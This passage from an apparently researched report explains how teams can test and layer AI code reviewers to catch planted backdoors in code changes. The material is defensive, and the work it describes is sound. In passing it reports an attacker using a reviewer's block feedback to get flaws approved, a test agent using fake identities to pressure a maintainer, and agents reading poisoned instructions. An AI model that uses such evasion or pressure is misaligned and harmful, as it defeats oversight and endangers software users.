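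The team then puts the same 100 flaws into 10,000-line changes, and the reviewer misses 25. The formula now gives a detection rate of 66% to 82%. On the 100 controls of this size, the reviewer raises three false alarms, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 1.0% to 8.5%.

Because the small and large changes contain the same flaws, the team can also compare the results flaw by flaw. Suppose the reviewer found 20 flaws only in the small change and three only in the large one. If size made no difference, those 23 flaws should divide roughly evenly, and a result at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests. The team would then have good evidence that this reviewer does worse on large changes, and a reason to make authors split them up.

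### When to repeat the test

The team should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, because even a clearly better model can miss flaws that the old one caught. On SecPRBench, with the same tool, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but it missed four that the older model had found.

Tools sold or published for security work don't reliably improve a model's detection rate. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 55.8% to 47.5%, mainly because it more often reported nothing, and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 cases it completed, and it produced 8.4 findings per review instead of 2.5, at about ten times the typical cost.

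New cases keep the test current. Lamb and colleagues add examples every week. The team should also hide part of the test set from the people who write the reviewer's instructions, so that they can't tune the reviewer to it.

### What a second layer adds

When two methods check the same change, a backdoor gets through only if both miss it. The best PRWeaver system missed 21% of attacks that arrived alone, and Lily missed 10% of backdoors in commits. If the misses are independent, the two together miss:

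0.21 × 0.10 = 0.021, or 2.1%

That figure applies only to backdoors that Lily can detect. For loosened permission checks, which it normally can't detect, the combined miss rate is still 21%. If half of all attacks were of that type, the overall miss rate would be 11.6%.

In the earlier example of a company that receives about five malicious changes a year, the AI reviewer alone would miss about one a year. With Lily added, the company would miss one every nine or ten years if Lily could detect every type, but one every 21 months if it could detect only half of them.

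Very large commits weaken both layers. The best tools in PRWeaver missed 78% of attacks when 24 harmless pull requests were in the same context, and Lily missed 17% of backdoors in releases. Together, the two layers would miss 13% of the kinds of backdoor Lily can detect and 78% of the rest. Splitting the commit would help the team more than adding another check.

A second AI reviewer also adds less than it would if the reviewers' errors were independent. The three models that found the most flaws in SecPRBench all missed the same 10.2% of flaws, compared with about 1.3% expected from independent errors. The other five models found only four of the 27 flaws that remained, so all eight missed the same 23, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. Some of those flaws may be hard to find, and the models may share gaps from similar training data. The judge may also have been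 wrong about some of them, or the answer keys may have been too strict.

A team can check for this in its own test by counting how many flaws both layers miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. It should also count false alarms directly, because if either layer can flag a change, the combined false alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two layers' rates.

### What human reviewers can take on

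Human reviewers are the obvious extra layer, but AI-written code is already using up their time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to double their output with AI.

By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, about 90% of them labelled as AI-written. It had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

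| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Throughout the period, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the company had no record of which ones did. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

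The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence about backdoors, since developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem. The company had embraced AI and put no limit on spending, so its reviewers may have had more to review than those elsewhere. But the volume of code is growing elsewhere too. Monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub figures that Chen and colleagues cite.

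Careful human reviewers also miss many flaws. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change with two planted vulnerabilities. One revealed sensitive information in an error message, and the other used weak encryption. Of the participants, 37% found one and 53% found the other.

These rates are probably higher than in routine work, because three of the four groups had instructions to look for security problems. Participants with that instruction were eight times as likely to find the flaws as those without it. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, did not significantly improve detection further. A team can therefore improve human review with little effort by asking reviewers to look for security problems.

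Working with an AI assistant does not by itself seem to make developers think about security. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 developers wrote code with AI assistants. None mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed security problems without being prompted, although most had said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive work. The group was small, and the developers were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's.

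These studies don't prove that an AI reviewer is better than a person, because they used different vulnerabilities and none gave both the same backdoors. A team can make that comparison by giving its human reviewers some of the planted cases, with their agreement. If a person finds half of what the AI reviewer misses, a 21% miss rate falls to about 10%. But if that person reads only one change in five and approves the rest because the AI review was clean, the miss rate falls only to about 19%.

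### Blocking or flagging

A reviewer that can block changes can stop a backdoor before it is merged, but it also delays honest authors. At a false alarm rate as high as PRGuard's 8%, developers would soon demand a way to bypass the check.

Flagging lets work continue while someone investigates. Lamb and colleagues describe a system that examines pull requests after the merge and alerts security engineers. Checking after the merge is reasonable if the team can remove the change before the next release, but it is too late if merging sends the code straight to users or if an automatic job runs the new code with access to passwords and keys.

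A team can combine the two by holding a change for human review when a finding has a working exploit or concerns login or permissions, and sending other findings to a queue. Someone other than the author should release a held change, and the team should confirm that person's identity, because the AISI test agent used fake identities to press a maintainer for approval.

An AI reviewer that can block a merge also gives an attacker feedback, which Alexopoulos and colleagues used to get nearly every known flaw approved. A change that has failed once should therefore go to a person when it is resubmitted, even if the AI then approves it. An AI review that timed out, skipped the change or read only part of it should count as no review.

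### A size limit, with an exemption for ports

A team can use the test results to limit the size of changes the reviewer may approve. If the reviewer meets the team's standard at 2,000 lines but not at 10,000, the limit is 2,000 lines. Authors have to split larger changes, and the team still reviews the combined result before a release in case someone has spread a backdoor across the parts.

Ports such as the translation of Bun are the main case for an exemption, because they are hard to divide and reviewers can compare them with the old version. A team could grant the exemption if the same tests pass on both versions, the tool's records show that it read every changed file, a runtime comparison covers the finished program, and a named person accepts responsibility for the merge. That person also needs to explain any code without a counterpart in the old version, because a port should not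 contain new features.

### Which lines a person should read

A person who reads every line may notice a problem that no rule anticipated, but most teams don't have the time. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, a 10,000-line commit takes 33 hours to read, and a million-line port takes over 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Under that pressure, reviewers who are required to read everything can end up giving the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted.

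The alternative is to send a person only the code where a backdoor would do the most harm:

- code that handles login, permissions or stored secrets
- build scripts and CI jobs
- new or updated dependencies
- code that opens network connections or starts other programs

A rule for finding this code should match folder names and also look for removed checks and new connections anywhere in the diff. In the invoice example, the commit removed the ownership check from an ordinary function for loading invoices, so a rule that only looked for "login" or "permission" in the file path would have skipped it. The rule should be stored in settings that the commit under review cannot change.

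The planted cases can test this rule too. Suppose it sends 85 of 100 planted flaws to a person, the AI reviewer misses 21%, and the person finds half of the missed flaws in the code they read. If those errors are independent, about 12% of the flaws go undetected. Having the person read every line would lower that to between 10% and 11% if they stayed equally careful over far more code. If the extra reading made them less attentive, the selective rule would probably miss fewer flaws.

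### When an AI approval can stand alone

An AI approval saves the most time when no person has to confirm it, and skipping that confirmation is easiest to justify for changes that could do little damage. He and colleagues recommend, among other measures, deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review, so that the choice does not depend on how busy reviewers are that day. One possible set of rules follows from the evidence above.

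| Change | What it needs before the merge |
|---|---|
| Within the tested size and outside the sensitive areas | AI approval alone |
| Touches a sensitive area or removes a check | AI review, and a person who has been asked to look for security problems |
| Comes from an unknown outsider | The same, and no automatic job runs the code until the person agrees |
| Larger than the tested size | Splitting, then the rule for each part, and a review of the combined result |
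| A port that the author cannot split | The conditions for an exemption |

The first rule depends on the change having little access to anything valuable, and on a test that shows how the reviewer performs on changes of that size. It does not depend on trusting the author, because an honest developer's agent may have read poisoned instructions, and the tj-actions attacker used a stolen access token. A team that has not run such a test has no good reason to let the AI reviewer approve anything alone.

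Teams should also have people read a random sample of AI-approved changes in full. This shows what kinds of ordinary flaws the reviewer misses and which parts of the code people have stopped looking at, but it will rarely uncover a backdoor. If one change in 100,000 is malicious and people read 100 a week, they will come across a malicious one about once every 19 years. The team therefore has to keep running its planted cases to measure how often the reviewer detects backdoors.
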